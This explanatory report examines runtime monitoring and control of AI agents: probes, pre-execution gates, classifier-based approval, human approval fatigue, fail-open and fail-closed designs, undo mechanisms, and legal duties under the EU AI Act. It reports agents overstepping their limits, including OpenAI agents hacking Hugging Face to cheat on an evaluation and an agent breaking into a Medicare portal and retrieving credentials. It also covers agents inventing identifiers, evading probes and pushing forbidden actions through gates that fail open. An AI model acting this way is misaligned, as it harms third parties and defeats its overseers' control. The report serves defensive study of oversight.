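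An agent may take an unauthorised action after an acceptable request. In the disk-space example, the engineer only asks for more space, and the first sign of trouble may be in the agent's reasoning or in the name of the volume. A monitor then has to detect the problem from the output, and these systems have been less reliable at that. At the stricter threshold, the Iris Cyber Probe caught 71 percent of harmful requests but only 62 percent of harmful passages written by the model.

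These classifiers are also trained to detect particular kinds of content. A probe for cyberattacks is not trained to flag a routine command that deletes the wrong backup, so an operator would need a probe trained on unauthorised actions, like the ones in *The Agent Knew*. Researchers have started to build real-time probes for other kinds of misconduct by models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from an internal signal that accompanies it. Goodfire's main example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation.

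A user attacking a model from outside normally can't observe or directly change its activations, but a model might learn in training to evade a probe. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well their probe would work against such a model.

One advantage of tool calls over streamed text is that the operator has little reason to stop them early. A complete call provides more evidence than a partial one and is just as harmless until the harness dispatches it. In the disk-space example, a probe that scores each token within a few milliseconds would finish scoring the whole call before dispatch, without making the agent wait.

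## Checking a finished proposal before it runs

Most preventive controls for agents act after the model has generated a complete tool call but before the call is dispatched. They can evaluate the whole call and block it from running, but they act too late to stop the model from generating it.

### Judging an action by what came before it

A complete call can still look harmless by itself. Suppose a company lets an agent read confidential files and also lets it email people outside the company. Each action may be fine, but an email sent after the agent has read a confidential file could leak the contents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* therefore defines a policy as a function of four inputs:

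π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class, and P is the path, or the steps the agent has completed so far. s\* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record covering all of the company's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would violate the policy. An ordinary permission check is a special case that ignores the path, so it can only allow outside email or forbid it.

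A gate evaluates every policy and combines the results into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

In the email example, suppose each file has a sensitivity level from 0 to 5 and the confidential file is at level 4. One policy scores an outside email as the highest level the agent has read so far, divided by 5, and scores every other action 0. Another policy discourages very long tasks, and its score is 0.1 at this point.

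| Proposed action | Path so far | Sensitivity score | Length score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Nothing sensitive | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Send an email | Nothing sensitive | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Send an email | Has read the file | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

If the operator holds any action that scores above 0.5, the agent can read the file or send an email, but it can't send an email after reading the file. The gate keeps only a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

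The sensitivity policy is crude because it ignores the email's contents. A message booking a meeting room would also score 0.82. A manager's approval wouldn't lower the score either, unless the operator rewrote the policy to include approvals.

The formula for combining scores also assumes that the policies are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same fact, the combined score is 0.75, although the second policy added no evidence. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 combine to 0.64, so the gate would hold an action that no single policy rates as risky. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* acknowledges that large sets of policies can block useful work in this way. The combined score also means little unless the individual scores are accurate probabilities. Kyvvu, a company affiliated with two of the paper's authors, is building a system on this design and for now treats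 the scores as severity ratings. The paper reports no experiments.

The shared record matters when several agents work together. For example, a bank may have to keep its advisers' knowledge of a pending deal from its traders. If an advisory agent reads the deal documents and then delegates a task to a trading agent, a record of what both have read reveals the problem, which neither agent's own path shows.

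Some policies depend only on the agent's identity, so the gate can evaluate them before the task begins. For example, it can refuse to start an agent whose instructions or tools have changed since the company registered it. This check happens before the model generates any action and doesn't require predicting what the model would do.

### The same policy before and after execution

An operator can run these policies in two modes. In prospective mode, the gate intercepts each proposed action and evaluates it before the tool runs. In retrospective mode, the same software evaluates logs of completed steps, so it would still give the email a score of 0.82, but only after the email had been sent. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that retrospective findings can still affect whether the agent may start its next task. Operators can also benefit from starting without enforcement, because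 they can record a new policy's scores for a while and see how much acceptable work it would have blocked.

Whether the prospective version counts as monitoring depends on the definition. Under McCann's definition, the gate is a governance boundary, not a monitor, and Fatmi likewise separates Faramesh's boundary from observability. Under Amer and colleagues' broader definition, which much of the technical literature follows, the gate is a monitor. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, classifies checks on each action before execution as runtime monitoring. It adds that such a check cannot assess actions the agent has not yet generated.

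### Checks that run alongside the agent

A check that starts before the agent acts can still finish too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks, called guardrails, that developers can attach to an agent's input, output or tools. A blocking input guardrail must pass before the agent starts, while a parallel one runs alongside the agent. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Input guardrails run in parallel by default in OpenAI's agent toolkit, so the agent may already have run tools by the time a failed check cancels it.

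In the disk-space example, suppose the engineer's request itself breaks a company rule, so a check on the request should stop the agent. The model finishes reasoning at 2.6 seconds and completes the tool call at 3.4. The harness dispatches the call at 3.5, and the volume is gone at 4.0.

| Arrangement | Check takes 2 seconds | Check takes 4.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The model never starts | The model never starts |
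| Parallel, dispatch does not wait | The check stops the model while it is reasoning | The alarm comes half a second after the deletion |
| Parallel, dispatch waits | The check stops the model while it is reasoning | The model writes the call, but the harness never sends it |

The parallel check that takes 2 seconds stops the model from generating the deletion, but the one that takes 4.5 seconds finishes too late to stop the deletion from running. The outcome depends on the model's speed, so upgrading to a faster model could break a safeguard that used to work. Making dispatch wait for the check's result removes this risk. Waiting adds one second to an acceptable run if the check takes 4.5 seconds and nothing if it takes 2, whereas a blocking check always adds its full duration.

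The check's position also matters. In the original example, the engineer only asks for more space, so nothing in the request would trigger an input guardrail. OpenAI notes that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. It advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

### Gates that apply fixed rules

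The simplest gates compare a proposed call with rules written in advance. This works well if the relevant facts are in a database, but checking other facts, such as whether the recipient of a payment came from the user or from a suspicious web page, requires understanding language.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to establish such facts but not to make the decision. For each proposed call, software fills in a form in which each field has a fixed set of possible values. It computes some values directly, such as whether the tool is on the list for the task, and uses a language model to determine others, such as where an argument came from. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. A language model drafts these rules before deployment, and a solver searches for any combination of values for which they would violate a stated security requirement. In the main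 experiments, people also reviewed the rules.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested the system against instructions that attackers had hidden in emails and web pages. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to take legitimate instructions from outside sources. With the gate, attacks succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time with any of four models, compared with 3.6 to 11.1 percent without it. The gate's effect on ordinary tasks varied by model. Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7 percent of them with or without the gate, while DeepSeek-v4-pro's completion rate fell from 76.7 to 60 percent.

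The gate did much worse on unfamiliar work. With rules developed for a different benchmark, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10 percent of the AgentDyn tasks. No attacks succeeded, but any gate that blocks almost every action would also stop most attacks. An operator who gives an agent new tools would therefore have to develop new rules before the agent could do much with those tools.

The solver guarantees that the rules are applied correctly, but not that the facts it receives are true. If the language model wrongly records that an attacker's account number came from the user, the solver will allow a payment the user didn't want.

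### Gates that use a language model to decide

Rules are hard to write for a coding agent because it can run almost any command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a language model as a classifier to judge the actions its coding agent proposes. Reading files and searching text need no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder, which the user can undo. The classifier reviews every other action, including shell commands and web requests, before the agent runs it.

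The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier that an action is safe. It also doesn't read tool results, which could contain instructions that an attacker has planted in a file.

The disk-space example shows the drawback of this choice. The classifier would see the engineer's request for more space and the call `delete_volume(volume="vol-7")`, but not the list in which the volume is tagged "backup". Its only grounds for blocking the deletion would be that the engineer never named that volume. Anthropic does instruct the classifier to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The gate is meant to block this because the job might belong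 to someone else. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

The review has two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model processes the same material again and reasons before giving its answer.

| | Acceptable calls blocked | Dangerous real calls missed |
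|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The second comes from only 52 dangerous actions that Claude attempted in real sessions, so the miss rate is uncertain. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some calls that the first stage rightly flagged. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

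Two stages also reduce the delay. Suppose the fast answer takes 0.3 seconds and the reasoned one takes 5. If the second stage reviews 8.5 percent of calls, the average delay is about 0.7 seconds, and 200 calls add less than two and a half minutes. Reasoning about every call would add almost 17 minutes.

Later tests used attacks designed to defeat the gate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that changes made in response cut the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 percent. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. Only 0.09 percent of the attempts succeeded on average without the gate, so this result is weak evidence of the gate's effect.

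### Human approval and approval fatigue

Software can pause before an action runs so that a person can apply judgment that no written policy captures. When a tool needs approval, OpenAI's toolkit pauses the run and returns its state, which the developer can store and use to resume the run once someone has decided.

The weak point is the reviewer's attention. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

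Reviewers also got worse as they handled more requests. They rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The gate's rejection rate stayed the same.

Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have helped little, because the testers caught only 6 commands that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 percent. However, the testers were working in a test environment on projects that weren't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer responsible for a live database. The results also favour a product that Anthropic sells. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

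Reviewers may pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, although many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends that a gate should request approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant part of the path. If a gate with auto mode's false-alarm rate sent only its alarms to a person, 10,000 acceptable calls would produce about 40 requests instead of 10,000.

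### What blocking does to the task

Stopping a bad action doesn't complete the task, because the agent still has to find an acceptable way to continue.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models as agents serving simulated airline and retail customers. In one version, the model that served the customer also acted as a verifier. Under a separate prompt, it checked each proposed action against the company's policy and sent violations back for revision. With GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke the rules, but the agent completed only 0.6 percent of the tasks without a violation. The paper's introduction describes the 94.1 percent as a share of episodes, but the calculation counts proposals.

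The same model without a verifier completed none of the tasks safely, so the verifier did not cause this poor result. The model's overall success rate, which includes tasks completed by breaking a rule, was 21.5 percent with the verifier and 21.2 percent without it. Most of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one case, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated system accepted it. Sah and colleagues note that verifiers that only read text have trouble detecting such inventions, so the 94.1 percent probably doesn't cover all of them.

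Their evidence on recovery is also weaker than it first appears. The agents completed 18.7 percent of tasks by any means when the verifier rejected at least one proposal and no software error occurred, and 21.3 percent when there was neither a rejection nor an error. The models usually failed whether or not the verifier intervened. The clearest drawback was that the versions with planning and verification used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and gave the finding their lowest certainty rating.

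Other gates have increased the number of tasks agents complete. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline tasks in which the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. They added four short programs that check a proposed change against the database before it is made. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42 percent, and a second set of runs gave almost the same increase. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent.

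The gates helped because a forbidden cancellation also made the task fail. Once the software has cancelled a booking that should have stood, nothing the agent says can correct the final database. If the gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the policy to the customer. This worked even when a customer lied about the circumstances, because the gate checked the booking record, not the conversation.

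Of the four programs, the one for cancellations blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the one for baggage blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. Reddy and colleagues also found no benefit on retail tasks where the tools already enforce their own rules. They wrote and tested the programs on the same airline tasks, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

Newer models can benefit too. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines coded checks with a model that answers fixed questions about the conversation. All eight agents improved on tasks that involve helping customers with phone problems. The share of these tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three attempts rose from 74.6 to 82.5 percent. When an agent is about to give up, one of the checks sends it back if it has skipped a required troubleshooting step. Results on airline tasks were mixed.

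### Checking a plan before the first call

An agent may be unable to recover from a refusal because of something it did several steps earlier. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a plan and checking the whole plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a kind of flowchart that specifies which tool to call at each step and under what conditions. A verifier program tries to prove that every route through the plan follows the rules.

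In one example, an airline allows a cancellation only if the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The agent plans to look up the booking, check that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it. The verifier rejects the plan because one path through it allows the cancellation without checking whether the customer has already flown, and the agent has to repair it. The rejection happens before the model has generated the cancellation call, though the plan already describes that call.

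The agent may still depart from its plan, so a gate checks every call as well. If the gate blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative. Agent-C also has the model look for an alternative, but the model has no verified plan to work from.

Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's success rate averaged 1.7 times that of the best competing system, and it had no violations. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 56 percent for the best alternative.

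| Configuration | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 54% | 44% | 13 |
| Verified plan | 56% | 46% | 10 |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 54% | 50% | 12 |
| The same plan with a gate | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Verifying the plan did little to prevent violations until the researchers added the gate. The early check guided the agent, while the gate enforced the rules immediately before execution. The plan can also include required steps that a gate can't impose by refusing calls, such as reading a file back after writing it.

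As with Agent-C, the absence of violations is expected, and the scoring exaggerates the gain in completed tasks because tasks completed with a violation earn no credit. On one set of office and file tasks, Opus completed 30.2 percent without controls, but only 11.6 percent without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6 percent. Preparing the rules took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, and they corrected some rules while auditing the results. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria cost about 12 cents per task, compared with 3 cents without controls, because it makes a new plan after every customer message.

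### When the check itself fails

A gate also needs a rule for what happens if the check crashes or takes too long. For agents doing security work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, meaning the action is blocked, if a reviewer is unavailable. By default, though, OpenAI's separate Guardrails library carries on as if a check had passed when it can't run, perhaps because a model's name is misspelled. Developers have to turn on a strict mode to get an error instead.

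Several of the experimental gates also fail open. Reddy and colleagues' gate lets a call through if the program checking it crashes. Sah and colleagues' gate accepts the agent's last proposal after three rejections, although fewer than 1.5 percent of the episodes with a verifier reached that point. The system in *Think Before You Act* allows a fixed number of revisions and then carries out the next proposal without checking it. These choices keep an experiment moving, but they let an agent get a forbidden action through by persisting. Auto mode instead stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to take over, or ends the process if no user is present.

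Failing closed can interrupt many tasks even if failures are rare. If a check fails once in 1,000 calls and a task takes 200 calls, about 18 percent of tasks will hit at least one failure. A gate that fails closed interrupts all of these tasks, while one that fails open usually leaves a single harmless call unchecked, unless an attacker has found an input that crashes the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes failing closed as the only acceptable default where a regulator requires the guarantee, and recommends backup systems to make failures rarer. Operators could also fail closed only for calls they can't undo, such as deletions and payments.

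### Calls that run other code

A call to run a script may contain only the script's name. If the agent has saved a script called `cleanup.py` that deletes `vol-7`, a rule that looks for `delete_volume` won't match the call to run it.

The gate can look for the script's contents in the record of earlier calls. Anthropic instructs its classifier to do this, and to treat a chain of commands as a single action. Auto mode also suspends any permission broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. Such permissions are common. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had approved all shell commands in advance, and another 43 percent had approved programs such as Python that can run almost anything.

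Reading the script helps only if its text is available and its behaviour is clear from the text. The text of a script that the agent downloads may never reach the classifier. Auto mode blocks code from outside sources by default, on the grounds that the agent has no basis for trusting it. Even a script the agent wrote itself might look up the volumes' sizes before choosing which one to delete, so the name `vol-7` would not appear in it.

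The remaining option, which *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* also suggests, is to check each operation as the script requests it. But the script might already have deleted other files by the time the gate blocks the deletion of `vol-7`, so the check would save the backup without preventing every effect of the call.

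## What can still be prevented once an action has run, and what the law requires

A gate that stops a script after it has deleted some files but before it deletes the backup prevents only part of the harm, but that part may matter most. Defenders of logs and alerts can make the same case for signals that arrive after an action has started. An alert can stop an action that is still running, the next action in a series, or damage that builds up slowly. It can also prompt someone to undo a reversible action.

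### How much harm an alert can prevent

Suppose an agent starts deleting a company's 10,000 customer records by mistake, one per second. The first deletion triggers an alert, which takes 60 seconds to reach software that stops the agent immediately. The company loses 60 records and keeps 9,940. More generally,

records lost = the smaller of N and r × (d + s)

Here N is the number of records, r is the number deleted per second, d is the delay before the alert arrives, and s is the time it takes to stop the agent. If the alert goes to an engineer who needs ten minutes to respond, the company loses 660 records.

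Suppose instead that the agent makes one payment that the bank can't recall. The company loses the whole amount whether the alert arrives a second or a minute later.

| Case | Agent stopped after 1 second | After 60 seconds | After 660 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records, one deleted per second | 1 lost | 60 lost | 660 lost |
| 10,000 records, 1,000 deleted per second | 1,000 lost | All lost | All lost |
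| One irreversible payment | All lost | All lost | All lost |

The 60-second figure applies only if the monitor can detect the problem from the first deletion. If deleting a few records is normal, the operator might set the alert to go off only after 100 deletions. The company would then lose about 160 records, but the monitor would interrupt fewer acceptable jobs.

Records made after an action has run also help operators set earlier controls. ProbGuard's forecasts, the retrained probe in *The Agent Knew* and Anthropic's estimate of its gate's misses all depended on records of earlier runs. Without such records, an operator would have to guess where to set a threshold. Using records this way protects later users but doesn't help people already harmed in the recorded runs.

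### Staging, delayed commitment and undo

An operator can make late alerts more useful by delaying when an action becomes permanent. One way is staging, in which the agent works on a copy of the data and a separate step applies the changes to the original. If the agent deletes all 10,000 records from the copy, comparing it with the original reveals the loss before any customer is affected, even though a gate that checks each deletion separately might have allowed them all.

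With delayed commitment, a service accepts a request but waits before carrying it out. If a bank holds each payment for 30 minutes, an alert that arrives after 60 seconds leaves 29 minutes to cancel. Without a faster monitor, the company can now recover a payment it would otherwise have lost in full.

Some actions can be undone after they take effect. In the disk-space example, an outside monitor receives the record of the deletion only after `vol-7` is gone. But if the storage service keeps deleted volumes recoverable for seven days, the engineer has almost all of that time to restore the backup.

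The operator now needs to prevent the permanent loss rather than the deletion, which is consistent with the critics' premise that nothing can prevent an action that has already happened. This works only if the period in which someone can cancel or reverse the action is longer than the time needed to detect the problem and respond. The agent must also be unable to shorten that period. If its credentials let it empty the storage service's recycle bin, it could make the deletion permanent in its next turn.

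Some effects are impossible to reverse. A company can delete a leaked file from its own website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Restoring a customer database after an hour doesn't help the customers who couldn't place orders during that hour.

Delays also have drawbacks. The engineer asked for more disk space, but a volume that remains recoverable still takes up its 400 gigabytes. Holding every payment for 30 minutes would inconvenience many customers to catch a few mistakes, so a bank might hold only large payments or those to new recipients.

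### Interrupting a robot partway through a task

Physical actions often take long enough for a monitor to interrupt them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for AI agents that operate robots. Software checks each proposed action before the robot starts. While the robot moves, a component called the Execution Watcher reads telemetry, including sensor readings, the robot's path and the number of retries. If something goes wrong, the system can pause or stop the robot, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

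In one of the paper's examples, a robot has permission to fetch an object from a shared workspace with reduced force and speed. When a person walks into its zone during the task, the watcher pauses the robot and requests human supervision, and the robot resumes once the area is clear. A check before execution could not have responded to the person, who had not yet arrived. For dangers that arise during an action, telemetry from that action may be the earliest evidence.

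Qin and colleagues compared their system with five others in 1,000 randomised simulated trials. Their system detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose during execution. Systems that checked actions only before execution detected none of these, though they blocked unauthorised requests about as well. Qin's system also reduced unsafe continuation, in which the robot carries on although conditions have changed, from 100 to 22.2 percent of cases.

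The researchers set the detection rate themselves, so it is weak evidence of how well a watcher would detect violations on a real robot. Depending on the simulated environment, they gave the watcher a 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of noticing a violation at each check. These chances average 60 percent, close to the 61.3 percent they measured. The experiment shows what a robot can gain from a watcher of a given quality.

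A monitor that misses a violation may detect it at the next check. If each check has an independent 30 percent chance of detecting the violation, the monitor has a 51 percent chance of catching it within two checks and 83 percent within five. Later checks help if a robot is slowly drifting off course, but not if its arm will hit someone before the second check.

Actions are also harder to undo for a robot than for a database. Qin and colleagues specify in advance whether and how the system can reverse each robot skill. But a robot can't reverse a collision, and if it is holding a fragile object, letting go would cause more damage. The safe response may be to stay still until a person decides what to do.

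### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, according to company statements quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The model was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the answer, it discovered a way into the non-public part of a Medicare statistics service. It ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

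Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the service | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
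| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took up to 54 to detect the breach and at least 29 more to tell the agency.

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for weeks before any person or software examined it for this kind of behaviour. Its security team found the breach in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. The company started that review only after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

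Information Age reports that before the Medicare breach, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A monitor that recognised those attempts as unauthorised, even after they had failed, could have prevented the breach by pausing the agent. This is the defenders' argument that a monitor can still stop the next action, which in this case was the more serious one.

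OpenAI chose the second delay because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The account was still incomplete. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

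OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, apparently without mentioning the breach (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*). On 16 September, the company publicly disclosed several other incidents but not this one.

Faster disclosure could not have undone the access, since the agent had already read the files, but it could have shortened the time that the portal remained vulnerable. The weakness was still there when Services Australia's staff tested for it, so anyone else who discovered it in the 88 days after the breach could have used it too. The government has since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports. The data was not especially sensitive, so the harm from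 the delay was mostly that the agency faced a risk it didn't know about.

Faster detection might have prevented more. Hashim cites research by the AI safety organisation Transluce, which found signs that OpenAI agents were trying to hack websites as early as 6 March. If OpenAI had noticed that activity at the time, it could have restricted its agents' internet access before June.

A delay as long as the first one can also make an action impossible to undo. If the agent had deleted records from a system that keeps deleted data for 30 days, the last chance to restore them would have passed on 19 July, more than three weeks before the date by which OpenAI had documented the breach.

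OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives models stored copies of web pages instead. It has also changed its monitoring and says the current system would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Blocking internet access would have prevented the breach even if no one had noticed a problem. Whether the monitoring prevented it would have depended on how quickly staff responded, because an alert doesn't stop an agent unless the agent has to wait for a response.

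Still, OpenAI's late review revealed the breach. At the inquiry, Kwon agreed that it might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed Services Australia. But searching old records is expensive. OpenAI put the cost of its review at more than $500,000 a day, to search about 50 petabytes of data with 7,000 dedicated GPUs. By October, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

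The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government backs all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Ofonagoro's *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

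A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten only the second delay. A 72-hour limit, for example, would have cut the 29 days to three but left the 54 days unchanged. It could also give companies a reason to look less carefully for incidents, unless the law also required them to monitor their agents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of duty. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. An agent that only tidies a company's servers would often not count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

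Four articles deal most directly with monitoring.

| Article | What it requires | Record or power to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Record |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, override or reverse its output, and stop it | Power to intervene |
| 26 | Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a risk | Both |
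| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on how the system performs after they put it on the market | Record |

None of the four provisions requires anyone to intervene before a system generates an action. Article 12 concerns traceability, so a system that takes a harmful action can still comply by recording it accurately. Monitoring under Article 72 is meant to show whether a system still meets the Act's requirements in use, and showing this may take months of data.

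Article 14 goes furthest towards prevention. It requires providers to design a system so that its overseers can intervene or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. But it doesn't specify how quickly the stop must work or whether the system must wait for a person before acting. An engineer with a stop button could not react in the 0.1 seconds before the harness dispatches the deletion of `vol-7`, but could save most of the 10,000 records in the earlier example.

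One paragraph of Article 14 does require a check before an action. If a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This check resembles a gate, because the system has already produced its output but the deployer can't yet act on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

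Some people read the Act as requiring such a check more widely. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that oversight of an agent is effective only if it covers individual actions. In the post's example, an agent reads, exports and deletes data. Each action looks harmless alone, but together they could be a theft. The post concludes that the system must allow each consequential action, deny it or refer it to a person, and record the reason. It also says each risk score should come with a margin of uncertainty. A score of 0.4 may justify letting an action through if the range is 0.35 to 0.45, but asking a person if the range is 0.15 to 0.85.

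This is an argument about what effective oversight should mean for agents, not a rule stated in the Act. The post acknowledges that the Act prescribes no particular technical design. It also describes Article 14 as a duty on deployers, but Article 14 sets requirements for system design, and Article 26 covers deployers' duties. Its argument is strongest for actions that are fast and irreversible, because a person who can only press a stop button has no real chance to prevent them.

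A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replies that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions, and adds that regulators don't check every keystroke of a bank's employees. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and promotes the open-source tool mentioned in it, answers that banks do score every transaction and send a small share to people for review. The two positions are compatible. Withholding the export permission would prevent the theft before the model wrote anything, and checking each action would cover agents that need all three permissions.

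Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk rules would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. The binding date for companies is therefore the one in the current, amended text rather than the 2024 version.

### Deciding which rules need prevention

In the United States, the main federal guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is voluntary. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 advises organisations to monitor AI systems in operation and to be able to override or deactivate those that don't behave as intended. Like the EU Act, it covers record-keeping and powers to intervene, but it leaves the technical design to each organisation. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February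 2026.

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, argues that such frameworks can't be turned directly into software rules. A company can comply with one and still have no effective control over its agent at runtime. Koch proposes a method for deciding where each rule belongs.

The first step is to pick out the goal, such as making sure that an agent doesn't destroy data the company needs. The second is to rewrite it as a control with seven parts:

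κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

In the disk-space example, a is the clean-up agent, x is deleting a volume, and r is any volume tagged "backup". The condition φ is that a second copy exists. The decision δ is to allow the deletion if the condition holds and otherwise to ask a person. The evidence ε is a signed record of the check, and the owner o is the team responsible for storage. Writing the rule this way exposes gaps, such as a condition that nobody can check.

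The third step is to judge whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. Under Koch's criteria, a rule is a good candidate if the harm must be prevented before execution, the necessary facts are available by then, the rule is precise and needs little human judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and the system can clearly record the outcome. The fourth step is to assign the rule to one or more layers. The design layer limits the agent's tools and permissions, the runtime layer checks or stops actions, and the assurance layer covers logs, audits and reviews. A further layer covers the goals and who is responsible for them. The last step is to name the evidence and the owner, so that someone can later check whether the control worked.

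Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Requirement | Suitability for runtime enforcement | Where the control belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive orders | High | Restricted vendor directory, plus a check before each order |
| A person must approve purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval before the purchase |
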